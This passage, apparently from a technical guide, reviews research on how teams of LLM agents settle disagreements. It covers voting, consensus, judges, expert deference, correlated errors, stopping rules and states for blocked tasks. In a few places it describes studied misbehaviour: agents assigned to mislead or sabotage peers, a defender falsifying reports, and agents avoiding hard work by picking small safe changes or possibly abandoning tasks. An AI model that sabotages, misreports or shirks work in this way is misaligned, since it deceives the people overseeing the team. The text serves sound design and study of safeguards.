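| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
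| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 59.3 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
| Hard mathematics | 8.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 23.2 | 26.7 |

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, published the main experiments without the judge or the mathematics. Their headline is that voting does better by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks and consensus by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. (A list of takeaways in the thesis has this the wrong way round, contrary to its own tables and abstract.)

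The headline result uses the 8B model's scores and depends heavily on the murder mysteries, where voting led by 26.4 points. Kaesberg warns that the 8B model had trouble following the instructions for that task under the consensus rules and when working alone. The 70B model had no such trouble, and consensus scored slightly higher than voting on the murder mysteries. Across the same three reasoning tasks, voting led by only 4.4 points with the 70B model, and by 0.5 points with mathematics included.

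Small gaps in the table may also be noise. One consensus rule required agreement from more than 50% of the agents, and another from more than 66%. With three agents, both rules need two to agree, so they should have behaved identically, but with the 8B model their scores on the multi-step questions differed by 3.5 points.

The advantage of voting on the reading task is more convincing, since it was about 13 points with both models. But consensus beat both voting and the judge on the questions that have no answer in the text and are worded to trick the reader, and the stricter consensus rules tended to do best. Under a vote, one agent that fell for the trick could propose an answer and win over the others, while consensus required several agents in a row to endorse it. A team that investigates faults has a similar need for caution when the logs may not reveal the cause, because a confident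 wrong explanation can be worse than none.

Votes also need a rule that forces agents to choose. Under approval voting, where agents can approve as many answers as they like, 59% of the discussions of general knowledge ended without a decision because the agents approved nearly every answer, which produced ties. With one vote each, the agents almost always decided at the first attempt.

*L-MAD* (2026), a newer paper, suggests that the right rule depends on the model as well as the task. In its legal-reasoning experiments, consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting did better with 8B models, which tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong. All of these models are far weaker than those in current agent products, so a designer should reuse the studies' method but not rely on their ranking. Care is also needed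 because, in the last column of Kaesberg's table, a single 70B agent outscored all three ways of combining a group on five of the seven tasks.

### When one agent knows more than the others

A vote gives the best-informed agent the same weight as the worst-informed. Discussion might correct this if the other agents recognised expertise and deferred to it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do so. Teams of four different models, with no assigned roles, discussed each question for four rounds and then took a majority vote. In some runs, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on that question.

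Each of the five benchmarks had 100 questions. The last column below gives the share of questions that at least one member could answer, which is the score a team would get if it always followed the right member.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
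| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert. Each percentage is the gap between the last column and the score of the team that didn't know who the expert was, divided by the last column. The same teams scored at most two points below the best single model on four benchmarks, and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500.

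Naming the expert raised the score on four of the five. With the expert named, the largest shortfall in the table is about 24%, although the abstract implies that teams lost up to 41.1% even when they knew who the expert was. Naming the expert also let these teams outscore the best single model on four benchmarks. An ordinary team couldn't use this method, because the researchers identified the expert for each question from how the models had performed on that question.

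Naming the expert helped less on three ranking exercises borrowed from research on human teams. In one, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent, the expert, received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking, and a ranking's error was its distance from NASA's. The team's error was 79% greater than the expert's when nobody named the expert and 82% greater when somebody did. In a similar exercise about a yacht fire, the figures were 56% and 59%. Naming the expert reduced the excess error only in the third exercise, about choosing a student president, from 99% to 74%, and that change is within the uncertainty of the measurements. These teams used two small, old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

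The transcripts suggest why. In one Moon exercise, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that the spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams whose members proposed more compromises had larger errors in two of the three exercises, and teams whose members deferred more had smaller ones. This is a correlation, but it fits the request-storage example, where storing requests for 48 hours is halfway between the two opinions and some customers are still paid twice.

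A team that is told which agent is the expert can still overrule it. In the ranking exercises, a program that submitted the expert's own ranking regardless of the discussion would have eliminated the gap between the team's result and the expert's. A designer who knows which agent has the information relevant to a question should therefore let that agent decide it.

The same habit of compromise also protects the team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the result hardly changed. Giving an expert the final word removes this protection, so the designer needs a good reason to believe in the expertise, such as a document that only one agent has read or a record of correct rulings.

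### How peers sway a representative

In many teams, one agent consults the others and then writes the conclusion. This representative could in principle ignore a mistaken majority if the minority had better reasons. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, using one representative, five peers and questions with known answers. They told some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer, and the representative read all five opinions, in random order, before it answered.

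Most models coped with one or two misleading peers out of five, but accuracy collapsed once three were wrong. With all five wrong, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A majority vote among the peers would also have failed once three were wrong, so being able to read the peers' reasons did little to help the representative resist a majority.

Other features of the arguments mattered too:

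- **Ability:** Misleading peers did more damage when they ran on a stronger model than the representative's.
- **Length:** A single misleading peer did more damage as its argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. On some questions about social bias, where the text gave enough facts to answer, this cost Qwen2.5 14B about 10 points.
- **Style:** Appeals to credibility or logic lowered the 14B model's accuracy on academic questions. They had no extra effect on the 7B model, which sometimes did slightly better.

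A representative that reasons before answering was also susceptible. But the experiment covered a single exchange rather than a long collaboration, and the main models date from 2024 and early 2025. The misleading peers were also following instructions, whereas a coder with a mistaken belief about the test environment is sincere and may be more or less persuasive than they were.

A designer can reduce the influence of the agents' discussion by restricting what the arbiter may choose. *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a drug acts from images of cells. Its arbiter is a language model that can't gather evidence and may select only a candidate with a recorded history of evidence. A program then checks whether the selection is eligible and, if it isn't, replaces it with the best eligible candidate. If the refund team used such a rule, the provider's documentation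 would count as evidence, but three agents' agreement on 24 hours wouldn't.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

Ko and colleagues had to instruct three peers to be wrong together. Agents in ordinary teams make the same errors without instruction, because they often run on the same model and read the same messages.

Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the agents share every error, they always vote alike, and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent.

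Real agents fall between these cases. In a simple model, all three give one agent's answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then *r*, and the majority is right with probability 0.7*r* + 0.784(1 − *r*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation among nine judge models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391. With *r* at that value, the three agents' majority is right about 75% of the time. If a wrong decision about the refund service costs $200, the expected losses are:

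| How the errors relate | Majority right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.4% | $43.20 |
| Correlation of 0.391 | 75.1% | $49.80 |
| All shared | 70.0% | $60.00 |

In the middle row, two extra agents at $0.25 each are still worth the $0.50, but they save only about $10, whereas independent agents would have saved nearly $17. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If three independent agents are each right only 40% of the time on a difficult yes-or-no question, their majority is right 35.2% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical argument for majorities, assumes that voters are independent and better than chance.

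Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges with average correlation φ as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this is about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same error rates were predicted to reach about 94%. Its best member scored 71.8% alone, and on two related tasks the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about one item in 11. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that predicted for independent judges.

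People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But other panels have shown the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't by themselves explain the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt and got about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a different family helped more than adding another prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed every one of its members. A designer therefore has to compare a panel with its best member on the team's own work before paying for the panel.

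Making agents answer before they read one another's work also helps. In Kaesberg's experiments with the multi-step questions, average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.8% when all three agents wrote a first draft on their own, and to 65.7% when they also saw one another's answers only between rounds. This protects against copying but not against errors learned in training, which the agents can share because they ran on one model.

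### Disputes over who acts

Agents that agree about the facts can still compete for the same thing, such as the right to edit a file or take a task. These disputes have no correct answer, and a rule in code can usually settle them.

The rule for settling conflicts still affects the result. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) considers agents that ask to move into the same cell of a simulated space. If the program grants requests in the order they arrive, a change in response speed can change the outcome even if every agent makes the same request. Refusing all conflicting requests removes this effect, but it may also stop useful activity. A fixed order of priority avoids both problems when some agents' requests clearly matter more than others'. In *S5-SHB Agent* (2026), a system for controlling smart homes, the safety agent wins any conflict over a device. A language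 model settles the other conflicts, and if it fails, a program scores the agents on past performance.

An auction is another possibility. Suppose two coders bid on two repairs by rating their own suitability for each. Coder A bids 0.9 for the double-payment fault and 0.5 for a currency fault, and coder B bids 0.8 and 0.7. If each took the repair it rated highest, both would work on the double payment. In an auction, A wins that repair with the higher bid and B takes the currency fault.

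Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, compared such an auction with two alternatives in a simulated game. Four defenders protected a region against two or four intruders for 40 seconds, and every agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model. In the commander team, one defender's model assigned all the tasks. In the consensus team, each defender bid for tasks, and an algorithm exchanged the bids and ensured that no two defenders took the same task. In the independent team, defenders produced bids in the same way, but there was no auction, so each took its own favourite task.

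Intruders got through in 15% of episodes against the consensus team, 32% against the commander and 29% against the independent defenders. Each figure covers 240 episodes under four network conditions: a perfect network, random message loss, loss in bursts and limited radio range. Most of the difference came from episodes with four intruders. On the perfect network, at least two defenders were committed to the same task in 68% of the checks on the independent team, but never in the consensus team. The commander also avoided duplicates, but it hardly ever sent a defender to look for intruders that nobody had seen.

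The defenders didn't discuss anything or have to persuade one another, so this result doesn't support consensus in the sense of Kaesberg's experiments. A program outside the models resolved the defenders' conflicts, and the models could adjust their bids only by choosing among preset options. When Ullah and colleagues let the same low-cost model set the bidding weights itself, intruders got through in 53% of episodes instead of 15%.

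Unlike an orchestrator on one server, the commander also had to send its orders over an unreliable network. Limited radio range raised its breach rate by 18 points but barely changed the consensus team's. The commander's model mattered too. On the perfect network, intruders beat the low-cost commander in 15 of 60 episodes and a commander running on GPT-6.1 Sol in eight of 60, though a difference of that size could be chance. When one defender falsified its reports, the counts were 22 and four, a much clearer difference.

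The game was simple: it had two-dimensional movement, perfect sensors and a clock that paused while the models answered. Ullah and colleagues also cite an earlier study of robot teams in which agents that reached agreement through debate did worst of four designs. Their own result supports using an auction, or a similar rule in code, to divide tasks among agents that may lose contact. It provides no evidence on whether agents should settle disagreements about what is true by voting, reaching agreement or appealing to a judge.

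### A procedure for choosing the arbiter

A designer can work through these steps before the run and write the answers into the team's instructions:

1. **Look for a test.** State the disagreement as a question with its possible answers. If a program can observe which one is right at reasonable cost, run the program and accept the result.
2. **Identify whose decision it is.** A question about what the owner wants goes to the owner. A clash over a file, a task or a budget goes to a rule in code.
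3. **Exclude the interested agents.** An agent that produced the disputed work may give evidence but may not judge. The same applies to an agent whose test or instruction is in dispute, and to one that has heard only one side's account.
4. **Look for decisive knowledge.** If an eligible agent has information or a proven record that the others lack, give it the decision and not just a title. If the expert wrote the disputed work, have it submit its evidence to someone else.
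5. **Otherwise, choose between a vote, consensus and a judge.** Collect independent answers first. A vote suits questions with a few definite answers and agents that are usually right. Requiring agreement makes sense when a wrong answer costs more than no answer. A judge suits written work and designs, where there may be nothing to count.
6. **Limit what the arbiter sees and chooses.** Give it the evidence for each answer in a similar length and format, without the number of supporters. Require it to cite the evidence for its choice, and have a program check that the evidence exists.
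7. **Provide for failure.** Decide in advance what follows a tie or a refusal to rule, and when the discussion must close.

The advice in step 6 to hide the number of supporters follows from Ko and colleagues' results, but they didn't test it as a remedy.

Step 3 can rule out every member of a small team. Suppose the four-agent refund team can't rebuild its environment and has to rule on the coder's claim about the three failures. The coder wrote the repair and the tester ran the tests, so both have a stake. The second coder wrote part of the same service, and the orchestrator assigned the work and may have heard only the coder's summary. As with a verifier, the owner can start a fresh agent with the code, the test output and the environment's settings, but without the conversation. Reading these and ruling takes four turns, which cost $1.00 at $0.25 a turn, and the two turns left in the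 run are too few for the repair. The owner should therefore appoint the arbiter before the run and call on it at the first contradiction, while the team still has enough turns to act on the ruling.

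## Deciding when more rounds of discussion are not worth having

An arbiter usually rules after the agents have argued, so somebody has to decide when the argument ends. If the two coders and the tester in the refund team each take one turn per round, a round costs $0.75. In their dispute over how long to store requests, wrongly choosing 24 hours would lose $80 a week. Another round pays for itself within a week if it raises the chance of the right answer by about one percentage point. But it may lower that chance, because agents also talk one another out of right answers.

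### Why agreement is a poor signal to stop

Stopping as soon as the agents agree can be a mistake, because their agreement may not last. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three agents that answer a mathematical question with 17, 17 and 13. A majority vote would return 17, which is wrong. After the agents read one another's reasoning, one finds its mistake, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. Weak models change their answers most. The small model Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to 64 of 100 general-knowledge questions after reading the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, which changed one answer after reading Llama's.

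Lasting agreement may also be wrong. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds. The models ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions on which they had disagreed at first.

Whether further discussion helps depends heavily on the task. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares the majority at the start of each debate with the final answer:

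| Questions | Wrong majority, right final answer | Right majority, wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 56.2% of debates | 0.4% |
| Multi-step facts (HotpotQA) | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| Finance | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Ethical judgements | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| All six sets | 20.7% | 3.6% |

Overall, discussion corrected far more answers than it spoiled, but on the ethical judgements it spoiled more than it corrected. The researchers describe the medical debates as more evidence-based, which suggests that another round is most useful when it can give some agents a fact they lack. Even so, about two-thirds of the wrong majorities across all six sets stayed wrong.

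The agents' own confidence is little help in deciding when to stop. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 10.5 points (out of 100) to an average of 89 in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points to an average of 93 in those that ended with a right one.

### Waiting for agreement to last

Ruan and colleagues' protocol, Aegean, accepts an answer only after it has kept enough support for several rounds. The designer sets two numbers. The quorum is how many agents must give equivalent answers, and the stability horizon is how many consecutive rounds the same answer must keep that support. With three agents, both are two by default. The protocol works like this:

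1. A leader sends the task to every agent, and each answers alone.
2. When a majority have replied, the leader sends their answers and reasoning to everyone.
3. Each agent returns a revised answer, and the leader again waits only for a majority.
4. If enough answers match, the leader adds one to the count for that answer. If a different answer has taken over, the count restarts at one.
5. When the count reaches the stability horizon, the leader returns the answer and cancels any work still in progress.

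Suppose the refund team uses this rule, and the tester quotes the payment provider's documentation in its first answer:

| Round | Coder A | Coder B | Tester | Answer with a quorum | Rounds held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours | 1 |
| 2 | 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 1 |
| 3 | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 |

A vote after round 1 would have chosen 24 hours. Aegean chooses 72 hours after two more rounds, which cost $1.50 and save $80 a week. If both coders ignore the documentation in round 2, though, 24 hours keeps its quorum and becomes the team's answer. The stability horizon filters out agreement that is about to change, but it does not check whether the agreement is right.

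Ruan and colleagues prove that the protocol eventually returns an answer, that later answers are never worse than earlier ones, and that any returned answer is at least as good as the best of the answers that some majority of the agents produced individually. The proofs assume that a majority of agents keep working, that a failed agent goes silent instead of sending false messages, and that messages eventually arrive within a bounded time. They also assume "reasoning refinement", meaning that an agent that reads several solutions produces one at least as good as the best of them.

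The paper's own results cast doubt on that last assumption. Llama's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 3% to 54.4% after it read DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but DeepSeek-R1 had scored 70%, so Llama must have read some correct solutions and still answered wrongly. The representatives in Ko and colleagues' experiments also violated the assumption when they followed mistaken majorities. The proof that the protocol ends is incomplete too, because it shows only that the leader can return an answer after two rounds of revision, not that any answer will keep a quorum for as long as the designer requires. Two agents could swap positions forever, and the experiments allowed at most five rounds.

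The evidence for the time savings is stronger. The comparison system waited for every agent in every round and took a majority vote at the end. With three commercial models, Aegean took 8.0 seconds per problem on school mathematics, compared with 49.2 for that system, and 198.8 seconds on olympiad problems, compared with 543.6. The paper's headline claim is that Aegean is 1.2 to 20 times faster, but the 20-fold figure comes from a heavily loaded local server and a comparison system with a six-round limit. Much of the saving comes from not waiting for the slowest agent. On the competition problems, the slowest model took 370.6 seconds per round and the fastest took 5.8.

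Accuracy was 97% on school mathematics, against 98% for the comparison system, and 47% on the olympiad problems, against 49.5%. When Ruan and colleagues lowered the stability horizon to one round on school mathematics, accuracy fell to 85%. It was about 98% with two, three or four rounds, so requiring more than two rounds of agreement didn't help. On the olympiad problems, requiring all five agents to agree instead of three took 26% longer and brought no improvement.

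### Adding up the evidence from each round

A stability horizon restarts the count whenever support shifts, no matter how much agreement came before. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in a 1947 book, keeps a running total of the evidence instead. Here it compares the hypothesis that the group has settled on an answer with the hypothesis that it hasn't.

Suppose a settled group agrees in any one round with probability 0.8, and an unsettled group with probability 0.4. A round of agreement then adds ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 to the total. Disagreement has probability 0.2 if the group has settled and 0.6 if it hasn't, so it adds ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10.

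The designer also chooses two error rates, here 0.05 for declaring an unsettled group settled and 0.10 for declaring a settled group unsettled. The discussion ends as settled when the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, and as unsettled when it falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. Four straight agreements give 2.77 and two straight disagreements give −2.20, both just short of the thresholds, so it takes five straight agreements or three straight disagreements to end the discussion.

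One disagreement in round 3 delays the ending by two rounds:

| Round | Agents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | 0.69 |
| 2 | Agree | 1.39 |
| 3 | Disagree | 0.29 |
| 4 | Agree | 0.98 |
| 5 | Agree | 1.67 |
| 6 | Agree | 2.37 |
| 7 | Agree | 3.06, so the group has settled |

With a low cap on rounds, the chosen error rates no longer hold. If the discussion must stop after five rounds, only five agreements in a row can end it as settled. A settled group that agrees in each round with probability 0.8 will do this only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so about two in three settled groups will be missed, rather than the one in ten the designer intended.

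Dependence between rounds does more harm, because it makes the test overconfident. Adding the scores is valid only if the rounds are independent, and in a discussion they aren't, since the agents have read what everyone wrote in the round before. If the rounds were independent, an unsettled group would agree five times in a row with probability 0.4⁵, or 1%. But if the agents simply repeat their first answers, the later rounds add no evidence. The group then has a 40% chance of agreeing in round 1, and if it does, it will agree in all five rounds and the test will declare it settled. This makes the wrong-stop rate 40% instead of the intended 5%.

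Even partial dependence between rounds is enough to invalidate the guarantee. If each round copies the previous result half the time and is otherwise independent, the chance that one agreement follows another is 0.7. An unsettled group then agrees five times in a row with probability 0.4 × 0.7⁴, or 9.6%. It can also reach the threshold over more rounds, so its total chance of reaching it is higher.

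### A sequential test on a judge's score

In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) applies Wald's test to a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. After each round, a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' positions match. A program compares the rating with two distributions fitted in advance, one for each hypothesis, and updates the total. Morandi sets both error rates at 0.05 and caps the debate at eight rounds. The outcome is "consensus", "no-consensus" or "capped", so a program that uses the answer can distinguish a group that agreed from one that ran out of rounds.

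Many of the paper's figures come from simulations, in which the test needed 2.4 to 2.6 rounds on average, against a fixed five, and identified the group's state correctly about 98% of the time. But Morandi chose the distributions to produce the planned number of rounds, so these savings only illustrate the method. When successive rounds had a correlation of 0.6, the error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%. This effect is milder than in the example above, probably because the simulated test usually ends before dependence has affected many rounds.

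Morandi then ran real debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 200 questions from each of two benchmarks:

| Questions | Rule | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Vote without discussion | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| School mathematics | Five rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| School mathematics | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
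| General knowledge | Vote without discussion | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| General knowledge | Five rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| General knowledge | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The vote used the fewest resources on both benchmarks, so no discussion was worth having for these models and questions.

On general knowledge, the test hit its cap on 99.5% of questions. Morandi had fitted the distributions to real debates, and the judge's average score was 0.93 for those that ended right and 0.95 for those that ended wrong. The score measured only agreement, and the agents agreed closely in both groups. Morandi considers it the method's main practical benefit that fitting the distributions shows a designer beforehand whether the judge's score is worth using. That seems right, but the fitting needs enough wrong debates. Each benchmark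 had 40 questions for the fitting, and at 99% accuracy 40 questions produce fewer than one wrong debate on average, so the mathematics distribution for wrong debates probably rests on very few cases.

Morandi expects four kinds of failure:

- The agents quickly agree on a wrong answer, and the test stops.
- They start divided and drift to a wrong answer, which no stopping rule can repair.
- They keep disagreeing about a question that has a clear answer.
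- They reach the cap shortly before they would have agreed.

When a debate ends without consensus, a prototype writes a report with four parts. The first is the contested claim, which in the storage dispute would be that repeated requests can arrive after more than 24 hours. The second lists who took which side and how their positions changed, with both coders on 24 hours and the tester on 72. The third is the missing information, in this case the provider's schedule for repeating requests. The fourth recommends a stronger model, a person or more agents. Querying the provider's test system would work better here than any of the three, so a team that adopts the format should add that option.

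### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

When one agent drafts and another critiques, there are no votes to count. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests whether such a pair can stop once the drafts no longer change in meaning. A small local model turns each draft into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The program calculates the cosine distance between the vectors of successive drafts, which is 0 when they point the same way and grows as they diverge.

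The loop stops when this distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. The two-round requirement, called a patience window, prevents one minor revision from ending the work. On the question of whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera, the second draft was 0.144 from the first, the third was 0.027 from the second, and the fourth was 0.007 from the third, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft instead of running to its cap of six.

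The full rule adds a quality check, in which a judge model scores each draft on measures such as relevance and faithfulness to the source passages. Shrivastava describes the loop as stopping only when the draft has stopped both changing and improving. The printed code, however, stops on whichever happens first, or when the critic approves the draft. To compare the rules fairly, Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 test questions and applied every rule to the same drafts:

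| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Critic's approval | 6.00 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Distance alone | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full rule with quality check | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best draft, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a cap of three rounds saved 53%. The paper's comparison with a cap of six therefore overstates the distance rule's benefit. The quality check stopped the loop sooner but more than doubled token use, because the judge had to read every draft. A critic that could end the loop saved no tokens because it never approved a draft before the cap.

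Keeping the first draft scored best of the practical rules, but the test used short factual questions, which one draft can often answer. The result may differ for a long report that improves with each revision. The same small model also wrote and judged the drafts, and its scores were noisy. Choosing the best draft in hindsight would have scored higher than any practical rule, which is another reason for a team to keep its earlier versions.

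The distance rule has another weakness for work like the refund service. Changing "24 hours" to "72 hours" in a long design document would probably barely move the document's vector, so the rule could end the loop just as the writer was correcting an important figure.

### A consensus judge and a moderator

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses a simpler sequence, in which one component can end the debate and another can settle it. The agents first answer alone, then read one another's answers, explanations and confidence before each revision. A consensus judge ends the debate when all the answers are equivalent. It may ignore differences in spelling or abbreviation, but not in dates, numbers or names. If the agents haven't agreed after five rounds, a moderator that took no part in the debate reads their answers and explanations and chooses one answer.

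The moderator is necessary because agents can't be relied on to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents try to agree on a number when none of them had any reason to prefer one. They still often failed, mostly because they ran out of time or stopped converging, and larger groups did worse.

A team can call the moderator before the round limit if the debate has plainly stalled. *HCP-MAD* (2026) has two rules for a pair of agents, both of which ordinary code can apply. The debate ends if the agents keep swapping answers, or if they disagree and each repeats its own answer over consecutive rounds.

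In the debates that *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines, agreement was often the problem. Of the failed runs, 59.6% received the label "premature consensus", which means that agents converged without independently checking the answer. In a comparison on six sets of questions, the label applied to 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. That gap is large enough to take seriously, though it is probably overstated, because the model that labelled the failures was told to explain why each run had failed, while the successes were labelled without knowledge of the outcome.

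Debates that ended after one round were right 82.1% of the time, and longer ones 46.4%. Agents agree at once on easy questions, so this gap doesn't mean the longer debates should have stopped sooner, but a long debate is a reason to check the answer. On two sets of multi-step questions, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. When a debate stalls, a moderator may therefore do better to request a missing document than another round.

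One component can also decide both when to stop and which answer to choose. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to do this. On general-knowledge questions debated by small Llama agents, the model scored 67.2% when it made both decisions. It scored 63.6% when it chose the answer after a fixed three rounds, and 62.4% when it decided only when to stop and a majority vote supplied the answer.

A consensus judge that checks only whether answers match will accept a unanimous mistake. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore replace the judge with a program. Each agent states a probability for every possible answer, and the program averages these across agents. It keeps every answer above a threshold, which it sets using earlier questions so that it keeps the right answer at least 95% of the time. If only one answer remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person. In the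 last round, the system did not act in 81.9% of the 586 cases where the agents had agreed on a wrong answer. Simpler thresholds on the averaged probabilities caught about as many, but without the 95% guarantee.

That guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance. A program that checks all four rounds and stops at the first with a single surviving answer has four chances to discard the right one, so in the worst case it could do so for 20% of questions instead of 5%. Fixing the round beforehand keeps the guarantee but prevents the program from skipping unneeded rounds. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) tries to allow early stopping with a guarantee by estimating from similar past debates how reliable the current answer is. The system acts on the answer once a cautious estimate is high enough, and passes the question to a person if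 the estimate is still too low after the last round. Its error limit depends on the past debates being a good guide to the present one.

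## Handling blocked tasks and passing them to a person

A person may take hours to answer a question from a team of agents. In the meantime the task isn't finished, and the agents gain nothing by continuing. Software that can only record a task as finished or in progress will record this one wrongly. Suppose the refund team needs a password for the payment provider's test system, and only the owner can supply it. Marking the work finished would record a false success, and continuing would cost $0.25 a turn for attempts that can't succeed.

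### States for unfinished work

Four more states cover most of these cases:

| State | Meaning | Who may enter it | Who owns the next action | Who may reopen the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The work can't pass the gate yet, but the team can probably repair it | The verifier, or an agent that lacks something it needs | A named agent | That agent, by submitting repaired work to the gate |
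| Awaiting input | Only a person can supply the missing fact, permission or decision | The orchestrator | A named person | That person, by answering |
| Failed | The work can't succeed safely within its present scope | The verifier | The task's owner, who decides whether to undo partial changes | The owner, with a new scope or budget |
| Abandoned | The work might succeed, but the owner no longer wants it | The owner | The orchestrator, which stops the agents and clears up | The owner |

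Nguyen and Tran define "blocked" and "failed" in roughly this way. The other two states and most of the assignments are suggestions, although A2A also has a state for a task that is waiting for input. Only the owner may abandon a task, because agents with that power might use it to avoid hard work. Cursor's agents avoided hard work by choosing small, safe changes.

A hard limit ends the run but doesn't determine whether the task is blocked or has failed. If the refund team runs out of turns with 11 tests passing, the task is blocked, since a few more turns would probably finish it. If the payment provider has stopped supporting refunds, the task has failed, and more turns won't help.

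Agents also need a way to report that they can't go on. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a scheme for work shared between agents and people, an agent can abstain and give a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence or a limit on its authority. A coordinator records the abstention and escalates the decision to a person or group with more authority. Many abstentions in one category may mean that a tool is missing or a policy is unclear.

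### A system that withholds completion

The fullest account of these states comes from Nguyen and Tran's case study. The main roles in their design are:

| Role | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Assign work, keep the owner's name current and start the check | Quietly do the work itself |
| Worker | Do the work and claim completion with evidence | Accept its own claim |
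| Verifier | Accept or veto a claim | Change the work |
| Diagnostic reviewer | Investigate unclear or risky cases and send them elsewhere | Accept a claim |
| Escalation board | Settle what remains unclear after that review | Take a case that skipped the review |

The verifier accepts a claim only if it meets 11 conditions. The claim must be for complete work, match the current objective and come with enough evidence. The task must have a clear owner. Nothing may rest on outdated information, and no block, serious warning, veto or recovery may still be open. The required check must have taken place, and any escalation must have gone through the diagnostic reviewer first. If a condition is unclear, it counts as unmet, which engineers call failing closed. The verifier therefore withholds otherwise perfect work if the owner's name is missing.

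When the verifier doesn't accept a claim, the claim is labeled "blocked" if the team can still recover, "failed" if the team can't continue safely, and "skipped" if the software hasn't yet decided what to do next. Without the "skipped" label, such undecided cases could disappear from the statistics.

A blocked task needs a recovery record before work on it can resume. The record gives the type of error, the number of retries, the next action and the agent that owns it. The repaired work must then meet all 11 conditions that apply to a new claim. The verifier is not allowed to make the repair, because the log would then no longer show checking and fixing separately. When a task fails, a person decides whether to restore an earlier safe state.

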